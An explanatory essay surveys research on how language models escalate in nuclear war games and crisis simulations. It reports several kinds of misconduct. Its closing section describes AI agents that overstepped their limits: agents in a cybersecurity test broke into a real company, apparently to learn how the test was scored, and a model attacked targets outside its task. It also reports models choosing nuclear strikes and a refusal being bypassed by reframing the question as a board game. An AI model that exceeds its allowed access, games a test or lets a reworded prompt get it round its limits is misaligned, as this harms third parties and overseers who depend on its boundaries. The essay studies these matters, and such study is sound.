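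GPT-5.2 behaved much as the theory predicts. Without a deadline, its highest action in a typical game was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached at least the level of a tactical strike in every game and won six out of eight. Its opponents did not expect the change. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of unfulfilled threats and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes.

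But the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories, such as an enemy plot to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. Claude's typical peak was about the same with and without a deadline. The result still shows how testing can mislead, since anyone who had watched only GPT-5.2's open-ended games would have thought it almost harmless.

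### One model, very different answers

Two later studies also tested GPT-5.2. In one, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, in which the models advised a real state in an invented situation. The researchers asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

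Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision, the last move of a ten-round game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it went nuclear |
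|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A crisis of up to 40 turns | Tactical strike or higher in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | A crisis of 12 to 20 turns | Tactical strike or higher in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | One final move, with no possible retaliation | Launch in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, as adviser to a real state | Nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |

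Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which means about 32 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48 per cent. A model that looks very restrained one answer at a time could take part in a nuclear war in about half its games. Game length does not explain Touchent's result, which also rests on a single decision.

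For some of the other models, whether they launched depended heavily on the situation. Claude Opus 4.6, answering in English, launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing, but never when the sides were level or its own was ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when it was already winning and the prompt was in English, but never when the same prompt was in Japanese. When Touchent kept the English prompt but told Sonnet to write all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. When Sonnet was told to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent.

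Few people would call a commander restrained if his restraint depended on the language of his notes. Repeating a question also changed some of the answers. Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of them. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The models' choices also depended on which state they were advising. On average they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models may have been at least partly predicting what each state would do. If so, their answers reflect what people have written about North Korea as much as any disposition of the models.

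### Whose objective?

Two wargamers expected to see Payne's results but at first saw very little escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, their article in War on the Rocks, describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI. The players could write any moves they liked and set their own aims. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

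The designers suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets, not from the model's disposition. They admit that their few runs of each version cannot rule out the rival explanation that models have learned to escalate from a literature full of deterrence and coercion. Their result is still a good reason not to treat Payne's 95 per cent as a general rate.

An AI that is peaceful only when it has no objective would not be restrained in a real conflict. A government that used an AI system in a war would certainly give it an objective, and an AI that fought people for its own purposes would already have one.

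### Human players in the same game

Researchers need people to play the same game to know whether models show less restraint than people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players. History is an imperfect substitute, because leaders in real crises feared real deaths and few crises have been serious enough to test their restraint.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison between human experts and AI models in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams facing the same choices. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

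Results for the other actions were mixed. In the first round, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon pick targets. The experts were often aggressive too. Expert teams that began aggressively were aggressive again in the second round 94 per cent of the time. Those that began by de-escalating became aggressive 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models.

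Telling a model in writing to show restraint evidently does not guarantee that it will. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the teams did. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. It may have given too much weight to protecting service members.

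Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models chose much as people did in the first rounds but diverged later. They mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk. They reasoned little about outwitting an adversary, whereas Payne's models, which were playing for territory, reasoned about this constantly.

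### What training changed

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) began much of this work. It had no human players and compared five models, some less trained than others. In each game, copies of one model played eight nations for 14 turns. All five models escalated at first, even when the story began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly over a game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar patterns in twelve more recent models in 2025.

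The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not gone through the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear. It was also generally erratic, so the comparison with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of safety training. Still, the difference suggests that training can make a model somewhat more restrained, at least in a text-based game. Rivera and colleagues warn that such training seems easy to undo.

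Later models have kept to some limits fairly consistently. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a state should try to acquire nuclear weapons, every model advised against it in at least 99 per cent of answers. The models were less willing to join arms-control agreements. Of two Chinese models, ERNIE agreed in 59 per cent of answers, while GLM refused in 72 per cent. The models could choose only whether or not to cooperate. In a follow-up that let them reject both options, all 14 answers that did so proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Conditional cooperation is closer than flat refusal to Schelling's idea of a limit that binds both sides.

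Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike. When Touchent presented the same decision as a move in an academic board game, all nine models took part. The models may have judged well what is a game and what is not, or changing the description may be enough to get round a limit. A war game cannot show which explanation is right, because it only ever gives the models descriptions of situations.

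### Agents that exceeded their tasks

In two cases from 2026, AI agents acted on computer systems instead of describing what a leader would do. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack that August in its *Brief independent investigation* and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR judged that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

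The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found similar behaviour in a fully simulated environment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

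These agents exceeded limits while doing a task. They were not fighting a war or following a rival code of war, and they had no enemy in the sense that Cortés or Cuauhtemoc did. The cases are still better evidence than the war games that a capable system may ignore a boundary while pursuing a goal, because the agents actually did so, and in one case this affected a real company. The newer model also exceeded its limits more often, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

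Most of the simulated runs did not end in such an attack, and some 500 of the agents in the July test did not join the attack on Hugging Face. Some of these systems may have been keeping to their limits, while others may have tried and failed or never had the opportunity. The totals do not separate these cases.
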